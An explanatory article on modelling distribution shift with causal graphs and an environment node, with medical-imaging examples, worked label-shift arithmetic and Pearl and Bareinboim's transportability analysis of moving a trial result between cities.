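# Representing distribution shift with causal graphs and an environment variable, and where the representation falls short

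## Causal graphs and the environment node

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a statistical model learned from and the data it is later used on. Shifts are common when a model is used in a new hospital, a new country or a later period. A shift can be described with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from direct causes to their effects, by adding a node for the environment. An environment is a hospital, city or period within which the data come from one fixed process. Arrows run from the environment node to the variables that a change of environment may directly affect.

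In one well-documented case, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a neural network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Its AUC was 0.802 on new Mount Sinai patients but 0.717 on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. (AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the disease above a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.) On a third set, from Indiana, the AUC was 0.756. This was not statistically distinguishable from the Mount Sinai score, but the Indiana set had only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to rule out a sizeable drop.

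Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays and 1.2% of NIH's. Mount Sinai's patients were on average 16 years older, and different programs extracted the diagnoses from each site's radiology reports. Newer models also have trouble with data from new hospitals. In *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026) tested a sepsis model trained on a Swiss intensive-care dataset on an American one, where it scored 0.665. A network of the same design trained on the American data scored 0.750.

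### Covariate, label and concept shift

X denotes a model's inputs (an X-ray, say) and Y the outcome it predicts (pneumonia or not). The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of each combination of input and outcome. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) defines dataset shift as any difference in the joint distribution between training and use. The joint distribution can be written as P(X) P(Y | X) or as P(Y) P(X | Y), and the standard types of shift differ in which factor changes.

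In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, a model trained on younger patients is used on older ones, but a patient of a given age with given symptoms has the same risk as before. In label shift, which older papers call prior probability shift, P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same, for example when a disease is more common at the new hospital but presents the same way. In concept shift, P(Y | X) changes, perhaps because a new treatment protocol changes outcomes for patients with given symptoms. Pure concept shift leaves P(X) unchanged.

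These types overlap. Suppose that at both hospitals a certain shadow shows up on the X-rays of 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of patients without it. A patient with the shadow then has an 81% chance of pneumonia at Mount Sinai's prevalence and a 9% chance at NIH's. P(Y | X) differs between the hospitals even though P(X | Y) is the same, so a label shift is usually also a concept shift in the broad sense. But a pure label shift cannot lower the AUC of a fixed model, because AUC compares patients who have the disease with patients who do not and so depends only on P(X | Y). The fall in AUC from 0.802 to 0.717 must therefore involve something besides prevalence.

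Knowing the type of shift also doesn't tell us what caused it. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, imagine a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators find that the inputs are distributed differently there, so they apply the usual remedy for covariate shift and give more weight to training patients who resemble the new ones, but this barely helps. The second hospital uses different monitors, which produce different readings for the same patient, so the measurements needed to be calibrated instead. A change in P(X) can come from the patients or the equipment, and telling the two apart requires a description of how the data are generated.

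### Causal graphs and d-separation

In a causal graph, every variable is a node, and the variables with arrows into it are its parents. In the graphs used here, following the arrows never leads from a variable back to itself. The process that produces a variable V from its parents is called V's mechanism and is written P(V | parents of V). The joint distribution of all the variables is the product of their mechanisms. For the graph smoking → lung cancer → weight loss, that product is P(smoking) × P(cancer | smoking) × P(weight loss | cancer).

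The same chain with both arrows reversed fits the data equally well, so the product alone does not make the graph causal. The causal part is an assumption called modularity, which says that an intervention on one variable replaces that variable's mechanism and leaves all the others unchanged. *Causal Inference* (2025) includes this assumption in its definition of a causal graph. If a government could fix everyone's smoking at a given level, P(smoking) would put all its probability on that level, while P(cancer | smoking) and P(weight loss | cancer) would stay the same. A change of environment works like an unplanned intervention. Storkey (2009), in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, points out that a model with its arrows the wrong way round can predict as well as the true one until the distribution shifts.

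We can tell from the graph which variables are independent of each other by using a rule called d-separation. The rule is based on three patterns that three variables can form.

In a chain, such as smoking → lung cancer → weight loss, the two ends are dependent, but they become independent once the middle variable is known. If the graph is right, knowing the smoking history of someone with lung cancer doesn't help predict their weight loss. A fork, such as lung cancer ← smoking → heart disease, has a common cause in the middle and follows the same rule. The two diseases are dependent in the population, but not among people with the same smoking history.

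A collider is the reverse. In lung cancer → weight loss ← thyroid disease, the two causes are independent, but conditioning on their common effect makes them dependent. Suppose each disease affects 10% of people independently, and people lose weight if and only if they have at least one of the diseases. Among people who have lost weight, 53% have cancer, but this rises to 100% among those without thyroid disease.

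A set of known variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain or fork whose middle variable is in the set, or a collider that is not in the set and has no descendants in it. If the set blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given the set. If it leaves a path open, they may be dependent given the set, but they need not be.

### The environment node and its reading rule

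A node E, added to the graph, records which environment each data point comes from. An arrow from E to a variable V allows the mechanism P(V | parents of V) to differ between environments, and omitting the arrow assumes that it does not. *Causal discernment and the direction of clinical research* (2026) gives this rule in nearly the same terms, using "regime" instead of "environment".

Butler and colleagues use lung cancer screening as an example. People aged 55 to 74 who have ever smoked are currently eligible, and others are tested only if they report symptoms. Wider criteria would let doctors find some cancers earlier, in patients who have lost less weight. The paper represents this effect with a single arrow from the screening policy, E, to weight loss, giving the graph smoking → lung cancer → weight loss ← E. The joint distribution in environment e is then P(smoking) × P(cancer | smoking)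 × P_e(weight loss | cancer), where only the last factor varies with the environment.

We can apply d-separation to the graph to predict how models will behave when the policy changes. The only path from E to lung cancer runs through weight loss, which is a collider, so smoking history alone predicts cancer equally well under either policy. Adding weight loss to the inputs opens the path. The extra input probably improves the model where it was trained, but makes its predictions unstable under a change of policy. In general, P(Y | Z) is invariant, meaning the same in every environment considered, whenever Z d-separates E from Y.

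All of this depends on there being no arrow from E to the variable being predicted, a diagnosis of lung cancer. But wider screening presumably also produces diagnoses in people who would otherwise have gone without one. If so, E needs a second arrow, into the diagnosis, and P(cancer | smoking) can no longer be assumed invariant. An arrow from E allows a mechanism to differ between environments but doesn't require it to, so adding one can never make a graph false. A graph with arrows from E into every variable is compatible with any change in the mechanisms, which makes it useless for transferring anything. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013) observe in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* that whatever one wants to know about the new population must then be worked out there from scratch. Each missing arrow is therefore an assumption that someone has to defend.

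The graph E → X → Y represents covariate shift, because X blocks the only path from E to Y. The graph E → Y → X represents label shift, because Y separates E from X but X does not separate E from Y. A graph with both E → Y and X → Y represents concept shift.

### Selection diagrams

Bareinboim and Pearl's version of the graph, the selection diagram, has the most exact definition. It starts from a structural causal model, in which each variable V_i is a function of its parents and background noise, V_i = f_i(parents of V_i, U_i), and the noise terms U_i have a probability distribution. The diagram represents two such models, M for one population and M* for another, that share a causal graph G. It contains every arrow of G, plus an arrow S_i → V_i wherever the two models might differ in the function (f_i ≠ f_i*) or the noise distribution (P(U_i) ≠ P*(U_i)).

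*The Do-Calculus Revisited* (Pearl, 2012) had required an extra arrow where there "exists" a discrepancy, which, taken literally, would make the arrow a claim of difference. The later wording, with "might", matches the reading rule above, under which an arrow marks a suspected difference and only the absence of an arrow is a commitment.

This definition is slightly stricter than the rule about P(V | parents of V). Suppose V equals its noise term in one population and one minus its noise term in the other, and the noise is 1 in 30% of cases in the first population and 70% in the second. The function and the noise distribution both differ, so the definition requires an arrow, even though V is 1 in 30% of cases in both populations. For prediction, the extra arrow's only harm is that it hides an invariance that someone could have used.

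### One node or several, label or random variable

A selection diagram has a separate S node for each mechanism that may differ between environments, while other graphs use a single E node with arrows to several variables. Both lead to the same conclusion about whether P(Y | Z) is stable. They differ when someone pools data from several environments without keeping the environment labels, because a single E is then an unobserved common cause of every variable it points to.

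Zech and colleagues' X-ray study shows how much this can matter. They trained another network on pooled data from Mount Sinai and NIH. It scored 0.931 on a pooled test set, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH. Pooling had created a fork, in which the hospital affected both the look of the image and the chance of pneumonia. A network could identify the hospital from the image more than 99.9% of the time, and ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861. At Indiana, the jointly trained network scored 0.815. When Zech and colleagues resampled the data so that both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the gap between the pooled test set and Indiana disappeared. When they made the rates differ tenfold, the pooled score rose but the Indiana score did not. Two unconnected S nodes, one for the image and one for the disease, would wrongly imply that the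 hospital's visual signature carries no information about pneumonia in the pooled data.

Authors also disagree about what kind of thing the node is. Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, treats it as a label without a probability distribution. His regime indicator for a treatment T takes three values: everyone gets the treatment, everyone gets the control, or some outside source such as the patient's doctor decides. Leaving out the arrow from the indicator to the response Y means that P(Y | T) is the same in all three regimes, so patients who happened to take a drug fare the same as patients given it by an experimenter. Dawid grants that this is often hard to justify. It fails, for example, if doctors keep the drug for the sickest patients. His graphs assume only the independences, so he doesn't read any causal claim into the other arrows either. Butler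 and colleagues adopt the same convention in what they call augmented causal graphs. They note that it may help to number the records from before and after COVID-19 as 1 and 2, but that a probability distribution over those numbers is seldom useful.

Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen (2016), in *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts*, instead treat the environment as an ordinary random variable. This lets them combine the datasets into one table, add columns for "context variables" such as the laboratory or the drug administered, and apply any standard algorithm that infers causal arrows from patterns of independence. The distribution of the context is then each dataset's share of the rows, which is an accident of data collection, but Mooij and colleagues argue that under reasonable assumptions the inferred arrows do not depend on it. Combining the datasets also provides evidence that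 a separate analysis of each would miss. In a randomised trial, for example, the only evidence that a drug works is the difference in outcomes between the two groups, which is a dependence between context and outcome.

For most prediction purposes, the choice between the two conventions is a matter of taste, but it sometimes matters. The probability that an X-ray came from a particular hospital is defined only relative to some mix of hospitals, and a hospital that nobody has sampled yet has no share in any mix. Proofs also cannot switch freely between the conventions. In a 2021 version of his argument, Dawid temporarily treated the indicators as independent variables, which he called a harmless trick. *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023) gives a counterexample showing that the conclusion can fail without added assumptions about which combinations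 of regimes are possible.

### What the notation assumes

Every version assumes that the environments share one graph. In a selection diagram, each variable must have the same causes in both populations, although the form of the dependence may differ in any way. If an arrow is present in only one environment, the shared graph can keep it and use a function that doesn't depend on that cause elsewhere. Arrows that reverse between environments are harder to handle. Mooij and colleagues give the example of a car whose engine drives the wheels uphill and whose wheels drive the engine downhill. Each graph is acyclic, but their union contains a cycle. As a partial solution, Bareinboim and Pearl suggest starting from the target population's graph and adding the S nodes to it.

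The environments must also share the same variables, and columns with the same name can measure different things. Butler and colleagues mention models that were trained on body mass index measured in a clinic and then given patients' self-reported height and weight. In this case, the graph can easily represent the difference by including true body mass index as a hidden node, with arrows from both it and E to the recorded figure.

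A further assumption is that the environment is exogenous, meaning that no other variable in the graph causes it. Mooij and colleagues list this as one of four assumptions. Their basic assumption, numbered 0, is that one causal model covers the context and the system together. Assumption 1 is exogeneity, which holds for context variables such as age and fails when a doctor chooses a treatment after seeing test results that are in the graph. Assumption 2, which is easily confused with exogeneity, rules out hidden common causes of context and system, and is harder to defend. In their example, an experimenter tosses a coin to decide which plants get sugar dissolved in water and which get nothing. If the records mention only the sugar, the analysis will conclude that sugar makes plants grow. The label "sugar" stood for both the sugar and the water, just as the label "Mount Sinai" stands for several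 things at once. Assumption 3 links all the context variables to one another by hidden common causes, so that nobody has to work out how they are related. Assumptions 1 to 3 are optional, and the analyst decides case by case whether to adopt them.

Finally, units must not affect one another. Storkey's example of covariate shift is a ban on smoking in public places, which changes how much people smoke but not the risk of lung cancer at a given level of smoking. A footnote excludes passive smoking. If it is included, a non-smoker's risk also depends on how much other people smoke. The ban lowers that risk, so P(cancer | own smoking) is no longer stable. Social networks and models that retrain on their own effects, discussed in a later section, violate both this assumption and exogeneity.

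### How the notation developed

Explicit nodes for interventions go back to two 1993 papers by Pearl. Such nodes have since had many names, including force variable, decision variable, regime indicator, selection variable and environment variable. Storkey brought causal graphs to the problem of distribution shift in machine learning in 2009. His chapter sorts shifts into six kinds: covariate shift, prior probability shift, changes of measurement, changes in the proportions of several hidden sources, and two forms of biased sampling. He draws their causal graphs without a separate environment node and darkens the node whose distribution changes. Pearl and Bareinboim introduced selection diagrams in 2011.

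The year after, Schölkopf and colleagues distinguished causal prediction, which predicts an outcome from its causes, from anticausal prediction, which predicts a cause from its effects, such as a disease from an image. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (Galstyan, Khachatrian and colleagues, 2020) shows why the direction matters, using the example of diagnosing a heart disease from recorded heartbeats. The heartbeat does not determine the disease, and a sick patient at one site can have much the same trace as a healthy patient at another, so there is no reason to expect P(disease | heartbeat) to stay the same across sites.

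Moreno-Torres and colleagues tried in the same year to standardize the vocabulary. One of the definitions of covariate shift they collected required P(Y | X) to change, while others required it to stay the same. They tied the terms to the direction of causation, so that covariate shift occurs only where X causes Y and prior probability shift only where Y causes X. They left aside compound shift, in which the environment changes several mechanisms at once, and which they thought was rare and, for the time being, impossible to solve. Butler and colleagues, writing about hospitals fourteen years later, consider it more common than not. Kull and Flach continued cataloguing shifts as graphs in 2014.

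## Medical images: drawing covariate, label and concept shift

Medical images are a good first test of the notation, because a hospital usually knows how it produced a scan and who labelled it. In *Causality matters in medical imaging*, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) sorted the shifts that affect such data into five kinds and drew a selection diagram for each. Their graphs have four nodes. X is the image, Y is the label a model has to predict, Z is the patient's real anatomy, which nobody observes directly, and D is a domain indicator, which is the same as the environment node E. Every graph has an arrow from Z to X, because a scan is an imperfect measurement of the anatomy.

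### Whether the image causes the label

Before adding E, one has to decide which way the arrow runs between image and label. Castro and colleagues suggest imagining that someone had digitally edited the image before anyone labelled it. If the edit could have changed the label, the image is a cause of the label.

Take a dataset that pairs close-up photographs of skin lesions with biopsy results for melanoma, a skin cancer. Retouching a photograph would not change what a pathologist finds in the tissue. The biopsy result stands in for the disease, and the disease shapes the lesion that the camera records. The graph is therefore Y → Z → X, and the prediction is anticausal. (Doctors only biopsy lesions that look suspicious, so the dataset also suffers from selection bias.)

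The causal direction is reversed when a radiologist outlines a brain tumour on an MRI scan. The radiologist draws the outline by looking at the scan, so editing the scan would change the outline, but editing the outline would not change the scan. The graph is Z → X → Y, and the prediction is causal. A model trained on such outlines learns to imitate the radiologists who drew them, which is not quite the same as finding the tumour's true edge.

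Whether a prediction task is causal depends on how people produced the label, not on what the label is about. If dermatologists label the same skin photographs "benign", "suspicious" or "malignant" by eye, then predicting their labels is a causal task. Labels that come from radiology reports, like the pneumonia labels in Zech and colleagues' study, are harder to classify. The radiologist looked at the image before writing the report, but may also have known the results of blood tests.

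The causal direction also affects whether unlabelled images are useful. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) assumes that the mechanism producing an effect carries no information about the distribution of its cause. For tumour outlines, extra unlabelled scans therefore improve the estimate of P(X) but not of P(Y | X). For melanoma, P(X) and P(Y | X) both depend on P(Y) and P(X | Y), so P(X) carries some information about P(Y | X), and unlabelled photographs may help.

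### The five shifts

| Shift | Graph | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Population | E → Z → X → Y | P(Z) |
| Annotation | Z → X → Y ← E | P(Y \| X) |
| Prevalence | E → Y → Z → X | P(Y) |
| Manifestation | Y → Z → X, with E → Z | P(Z \| Y) |
| Acquisition | either chain, with E → X | P(X \| Z) |

In a population shift, the patients differ, for example in age, sex, diet or genetics. Suppose researchers train a tumour-outlining model on mostly older patients, and ordinary clinics then use it on younger ones. Brains change in size and appearance with age, so the scans look different, but radiologists would outline any given scan the same way as before. The old model therefore remains valid in principle, but a model too simple to fit every scan will fit best where the training scans were most common. The usual correction is to weight each training scan x by P_new(x) / P_train(x), as described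 earlier.

Reweighting cannot make up for scans that are missing from the training data. In *RadEdit*, Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023) tested a model that outlines lungs on chest X-rays. They used an image generator to add abnormalities that the model had rarely or never seen in training, and the model mislabelled the edited lungs.

In an annotation shift, the images are the same but people label them differently. Hospitals may use different grading scales, or one may have senior radiologists label the images while another uses trainees. A model cannot learn the new convention from the old labels. Castro and colleagues see no clear solution, and expect that the labels may have to be recalibrated or some of them redone.

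In a prevalence shift, the disease becomes more or less common but looks the same. This is the easiest anticausal shift to correct, and a worked example follows.

In a manifestation shift, the disease appears differently in the body from one environment to another. Pérez-García and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung. Doctors treat it with a chest drain, so the drain and the disease appear together in many datasets. When the researchers edited the pneumothorax out of X-rays but left the drain in, a classifier still detected the disease. Such a model would give false positives for patients whose lung had recovered but who still had the drain. Correcting a manifestation shift requires strong assumptions about how the disease's appearance differs between environments.

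In an acquisition shift, the scanner or its settings differ but the anatomy is the same. For instance, the training scans might come from a powerful research scanner, while clinics use a weaker one. The usual remedies are to align the images, standardise their brightness, or translate them into the style of the other scanner.

The effect of an acquisition shift depends on the direction of prediction. In tumour outlining, the only path from E to Y is E → X → Y, and conditioning on the image X blocks it, so the shift is a covariate shift. In melanoma diagnosis, X is a collider on the path E → X ← Z ← Y, so conditioning on X opens the path and P(Y | X) can change. For example, a dark patch that indicates disease in one machine's images might be noise in another's.

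Surveys classify acquisition shifts inconsistently. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) restricts covariate shift to tasks where X causes Y, but then counts acquisition shifts as covariate shifts without that restriction. Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, list scanner differences under both covariate shift and conditional shift, in which P(X | Y) changes. According to the graphs, scanner differences are covariate shift in outlining tasks and conditional shift in diagnosis.

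### The independence behind each type

Without Z, the three classic types of shift have the graphs given in the previous section. The independence that each graph implies also follows from writing the joint distribution as a product of mechanisms.

For covariate shift, E → X → Y, the joint distribution of X and Y in environment e is P_e(X) P(Y | X). Dividing by P_e(X) leaves P(Y | X), which does not depend on e, so Y is independent of E given X.

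For label shift, the graph is E → Y → X, and the joint distribution of X and Y in environment e is P_e(Y) P(X | Y). Dividing by P_e(Y) leaves P(X | Y), which doesn't depend on e, so X is independent of E given Y.

For pure concept shift, X → Y ← E, the joint distribution is P(X) P_e(Y | X). Summing over Y leaves P(X), so X is independent of E. This independence holds only while Y is unknown, because Y is a collider.

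Hospitals can check the last of these independences using images alone. Checking the other two also requires labels from the new hospital, which are often unavailable when a model goes into use.

Without Z, manifestation shifts become Y → X ← E, as do acquisition shifts in anticausal tasks. Y is then independent of E, but P(X | Y) changes with E. Butler and colleagues call this an anticausal features shift, while Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, includes it under concept shift. The graph guarantees only that the prevalence stays the same, so it gives a classifier no stable relation between the image and the disease to use.

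### A worked example of label shift

Suppose a test, such as a classifier applied to X-rays, is positive for 90% of people with a disease (its sensitivity) and negative for 90% of people without it (its specificity). At a prevalence of 10%, a group of 1,000 people includes 100 with the disease, of whom 90 test positive, and 900 without it, of whom 90 also test positive. Someone who tests positive therefore has a 50% chance of having the disease.

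Now suppose the prevalence rises to 30%. Of the 300 people with the disease, 270 test positive, as do 70 of the 700 without it. The chance of disease after a positive test is then 270 out of 340, or about 79%. After a negative test, it rises from 1.2% to 4.5%. Sensitivity and specificity, which together make up P(X | Y), have not changed.

An analyst who compared only P(Y | X) before and after would report a concept shift, and might look for a change in diagnostic criteria. P(X) has also changed, since 34% of people now test positive instead of 18%. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that the usual definition of label shift doesn't specify what happens to P(X). In the graph E → Y → X, a single arrow from E accounts for all of these changes.

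The graph also implies that only the starting odds of disease need updating. By Bayes' rule, a positive result multiplies these odds by 9, the ratio of 90% to 10%. Odds of 1 to 9 become 1 to 1, and odds of 3 to 7 become 27 to 7. We can work out the new prevalence without any labels. If the prevalence is p, the share of people who test positive is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p). Setting this equal to 34% gives p = 30%.

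Tasche shows that this shortcut does not carry over to covariate shift. Suppose that radiologists at every hospital refer 20% of patients with a small shadow on their X-ray and 80% of those with a large one. If the input is reduced to whether there is a shadow, the referral rate for patients with one is 50% at a hospital where the two sizes are equally common, but 65% where three-quarters of the shadows are large. P(Y | X) therefore differs between these hospitals when X is the simplified image, even though it is the same when X is the full image. Tasche proves that, as long as the new inputs stay within the range of the old ones, covariate shift is guaranteed to still hold after a simplification only if the simplified input keeps all the information the original had about the label.

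We can see why from the graphs. In E → Y → X, Y still blocks the path from E to any summary of X, but in E → X → Y, a summary of X may not block the path from E to Y. This matters for neural networks, which reduce an image to a short list of numbers before making a prediction.

Label shift is also a problem for training methods designed to find a relation P(Y | X) shared by all environments. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) discusses one such method, invariant risk minimisation, for sentiment classification. The writer's sentiment causes the choice of words, so P(Y | X) changes whenever positive texts become more common.

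### Changes that would have to cancel

The graphs for covariate shift and pure concept shift both have an arrow from X to Y. When Y causes X instead, as in diagnosis, these shifts generally occur only by coincidence.

If the prevalence for the same test again rises from 10% to 30%, but this time as a pure covariate shift, P(Y | X) must stay fixed. The chance of disease must therefore remain 50% after a positive result and 1.2% after a negative one. This happens only if the sensitivity rises to 98.3% and the specificity falls to 57.9%. The condition is harder to meet for images, because P(Y | X) must stay the same for every possible image, not just for two test results.

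In a pure concept shift, P(Y | X) changes while the share of positive results stays at 18%. If the prevalence rises to 30% and the specificity stays at 90%, the share stays at 18% only if the sensitivity falls to 36.7%. A pure concept shift can also occur with the prevalence unchanged, but then the images of sick and healthy patients must change in ways that exactly offset each other.

Arrows from E cannot express this kind of cancellation. An arrow only allows a mechanism to change, so a graph with arrows from E to both X and Y is compatible with changes that cancel and with changes that don't. It implies no independence between E and the other two variables. Anyone who knew that P(Y | X) was stable would have to state that as a separate assumption.

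How much this limit matters depends on how often such cancellations occur. Schölkopf and colleagues argue that if the mechanism producing an effect changes, there is no reason to expect the distribution of its cause to change at the same time. They find this plausible for mechanisms of nature, but it is less plausible for hospitals, since a specialist centre may well have both sicker patients and better scanners. Even if the two changes tend to occur together, a precise cancellation would still be a coincidence. Methods that infer causal graphs from data usually rule out such coincidences by assuming faithfulness.

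*Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes one exception: covariate shift and label shift can both hold if the input determines the label with certainty. Near-certainty gives almost the same result. If a test had a sensitivity and specificity of 99.9%, tripling the prevalence from 10% to 30% would only raise the chance of disease after a positive result from 99.1% to 99.8%. Another exception is a hospital that chooses patients purely by looking at their images, because P(Y | X) then stays the same whichever way causation runs. But this is selection, which the graph has to represent with a different kind of node.

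The limit also applies only when all the inputs are effects of Y. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) considers models whose inputs include both causes and effects of Y. Suppose a model predicts lung cancer from a patient's smoking history and X-ray, with the graph E → smoking → cancer → X-ray. If smoking becomes more common, so does cancer, and the distribution of both inputs changes. But conditioning on smoking blocks the path from E to cancer, and adding the X-ray does not open another, so P(cancer | smoking, X-ray) is guaranteed to stay the same. An arrow from E to the X-ray, perhaps because of a new scanner, would remove this guarantee, just as the arrow from E to weight loss did in the screening example. Castro and colleagues similarly suggest giving the model each patient's age as well as the image if hospitals differ in the ages of their patients.

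### One statistical shift, several graphs

As with the sepsis model, knowing the type of shift in medical images is not enough to choose the right repair. A covariate shift in tumour outlining can come from different patients (E → Z) or from a different scanner (E → X). In both cases, Y is independent of E given X. If the patients differ, the remedy is to reweight the training scans or collect scans of similar people. If the scanner differs, the remedy is to harmonise the images, and reweighting may be useless if none of the training scans resemble the new ones. Butler and colleagues trace changes in P(Y | X) to a changed mechanism, a change in a hidden common cause, or selection, each of which needs a different solution.

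The test from the previous example shows how this can happen. Its chance of disease after a positive result rose from 50% to 79% because of prevalence, but other changes could produce the same rise:

| What changed | Graph | Share positive | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence rises to 30% | E → Y → X | 34% | Update the prevalence |
| A better scanner raises specificity to 97.4% | Y → X ← E | 11% | Recalibrate for the scanner |
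| Radiologists, labelling by eye, now call 79% of positive images diseased | X → Y ← E | 18% | Agree on criteria and relabel |

Correcting for the wrong kind of shift can be worse than doing nothing. Suppose the hospital has bought the better scanner, but its analysts assume a label shift and use the earlier formula to estimate the prevalence. With 11% of results positive, they would calculate a prevalence of 1.7%, when it is still 10%. They would then tell patients who test positive that their chance of disease is 13%, when it is 79%.

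The share of positive results differs between the three rows, but the cause of a real shift is harder to identify because its size is unknown, and a small change in prevalence can affect a model's outputs in much the same way as a change of scanner. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to distinguish the two without labels from the new hospital. The method first estimates the new prevalence, assuming a label shift. It then resamples the old data to match that prevalence and compares the old and new images. If the difference has disappeared, prevalence explains the shift. Otherwise, the images themselves have changed, and a further check of the model's outputs shows whether prevalence has changed too.

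The researchers tested this on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina, creating shifts by resampling real data. With 1,000 new images, the method correctly identified 95% of prevalence shifts and 85% of mixed ones. With 500 images, or 250 mammogram exams, it identified 89% of acquisition shifts. (The paper defines label shift as keeping P(Y | X) fixed, which seems to be a slip, since resampling by label keeps P(X | Y) fixed.) However, the method cannot tell a population shift from an acquisition shift, because both change the images and nobody observes the anatomy that would distinguish them. One way around this would be to scan the same patients on both machines, which holds the anatomy, Z, fixed.

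An earlier mammography study shows how correcting for a shift can depend on knowing the graph. In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023) trained a model to detect breast cancer and tested it on three makes of scanner that were not used to set its threshold. The model still ranked patients about as well as before, but its scores on the new scanners were often too high or too low for the old threshold. The researchers corrected this by stretching the scores from each new scanner until their distribution matched the original one. On the worst-affected scanner, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier, rose from 0.30 to 0.65. It barely changed on the other two.

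The researchers acknowledge that this correction assumes roughly the same prevalence on every scanner. If the prevalence had risen from 10% to 30%, forcing the share of positive results back to 18% would make the model miss at least 40% of the people with the disease.

With data from real hospitals, it can be hard to say which arrows are responsible for a shift. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025) tested a model trained at Duke University on mammograms from Emory University and the company iCAD. The model first classifies the edge of a breast mass, for example as smooth or spiky, and then predicts whether the mass is cancerous. The first task is causal because radiologists judge the edge by looking at the image, and the second is anticausal because a biopsy establishes whether there is cancer. The AUC for classifying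 edges fell from 0.95 at Duke to 0.63 at Emory and 0.70 at iCAD. Cancer prediction worsened less, and its confidence intervals for the three sites overlapped.

An annotation shift could explain much of this. A single radiologist labelled the edges in Duke's training data, while Emory and iCAD supplied their own labels, and biopsies leave less room for differences of opinion. There may also have been an acquisition shift, since most of Duke's test images came from GE machines and all of Emory's came from Hologic ones. The make of scanner is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because GE machines also produced about half of iCAD's images. The samples were small, with 49 patients in Duke's test set and 58 in Emory's. Having the same radiologists relabel the edges at all three sites would be a more direct test. If the gap in AUC remained, the cause would have to lie in the patients, the scanners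 or the way each site chose its cases.

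## A drug trial moved from Los Angeles to New York

Causal graphs can also show whether the result of an experiment will hold elsewhere. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, imagine a randomised trial in Los Angeles that measures the effect of a treatment X on an outcome Y. Officials in New York want to know the treatment's effect there but cannot run a trial. They only have records of which New Yorkers took the treatment and how they fared. A third variable, Z, was recorded in both cities, and its distribution differs between them.

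The New York records alone are not enough, because people who choose a treatment may differ from people who don't. P(y | x) is the distribution of outcomes among people who received treatment x, while P(y | do(x)) is the distribution if everyone were given it. A randomised trial estimates P(y | do(x)). The officials want to know P*(y | do(x)), where the asterisk denotes New York.

### Three diagrams and three formulas

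The answer depends on what Z is. Pearl and Bareinboim consider three possibilities for Z and draw a selection diagram for each. In each diagram, a node S points to the variable whose mechanism may differ between the cities. All three diagrams also contain the arrow X → Y and a hidden common cause of X and Y, such as general health.

| What Z is | Other arrows | Formula for P*(y \| do(x)) |
|---|---|---|
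| Age | S → Z, Z → X, Z → Y | Σ_z P(y \| do(x), z) P*(z) |
| Language skills, a proxy for age | S → Z ← age, age → X, age → Y | P(y \| do(x)) |
| A biomarker affected by the treatment | S → Z, X → Z → Y | Σ_z P(y \| do(x), z) P*(z \| x) |

The formulas rely on a property called s-admissibility. To check a set of variables for it, we delete every arrow into X, because randomisation decides who gets the treatment in a trial. The set is s-admissible if, together with X, it d-separates Y from the S nodes in the remaining graph. The outcome then has the same distribution in both cities among people who have the same values of those variables and are given the same treatment. We can ignore an S node that points only at X, since a drug's effect doesn't change if New Yorkers are keener to take it.

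For age and the biomarker, we start by averaging over the values of Z:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P*(y | do(x), z) P*(z | do(x))

This holds for any Z, but New York's records don't directly supply either factor on the right.

If Z is age, the only path from S to Y is S → Z → Y, and conditioning on Z blocks it. Age is therefore s-admissible, and we can replace P*(y | do(x), z) with P(y | do(x), z) from the Los Angeles trial. The treatment does not change anyone's age, so P*(z | do(x)) equals P*(z), the share of New Yorkers of each age. This gives the formula in the table, which demographers have long used and call standardisation.

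Now suppose that nobody recorded age, and Z is language proficiency, which affects neither the treatment nor the outcome. The two cities have the same age distribution, but New Yorkers acquire language skills earlier. On the path S → Z ← age → Y, Z is a collider, so the path is blocked as long as we don't condition on Z. The empty set is therefore s-admissible, and the Los Angeles result applies to New York unchanged. Adjusting for Z would introduce an error, because New Yorkers with a given proficiency differ in age from Angelenos with the same proficiency, and age affects how people respond to the treatment.

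If New Yorkers really were older, S would have to point at age instead. The path S → age → Y would then be open, and conditioning on language skills or any other recorded variable would not block it.

In the last diagram, the treatment affects Z, a biomarker such as cholesterol, which in turn affects the disease. Pearl and Bareinboim suggest thinking of the two populations as the same city at different times. A long trial shows that cholesterol predicts heart disease, manufacturers rush to sell products that lower cholesterol, and people's cholesterol then responds differently to the original drug.

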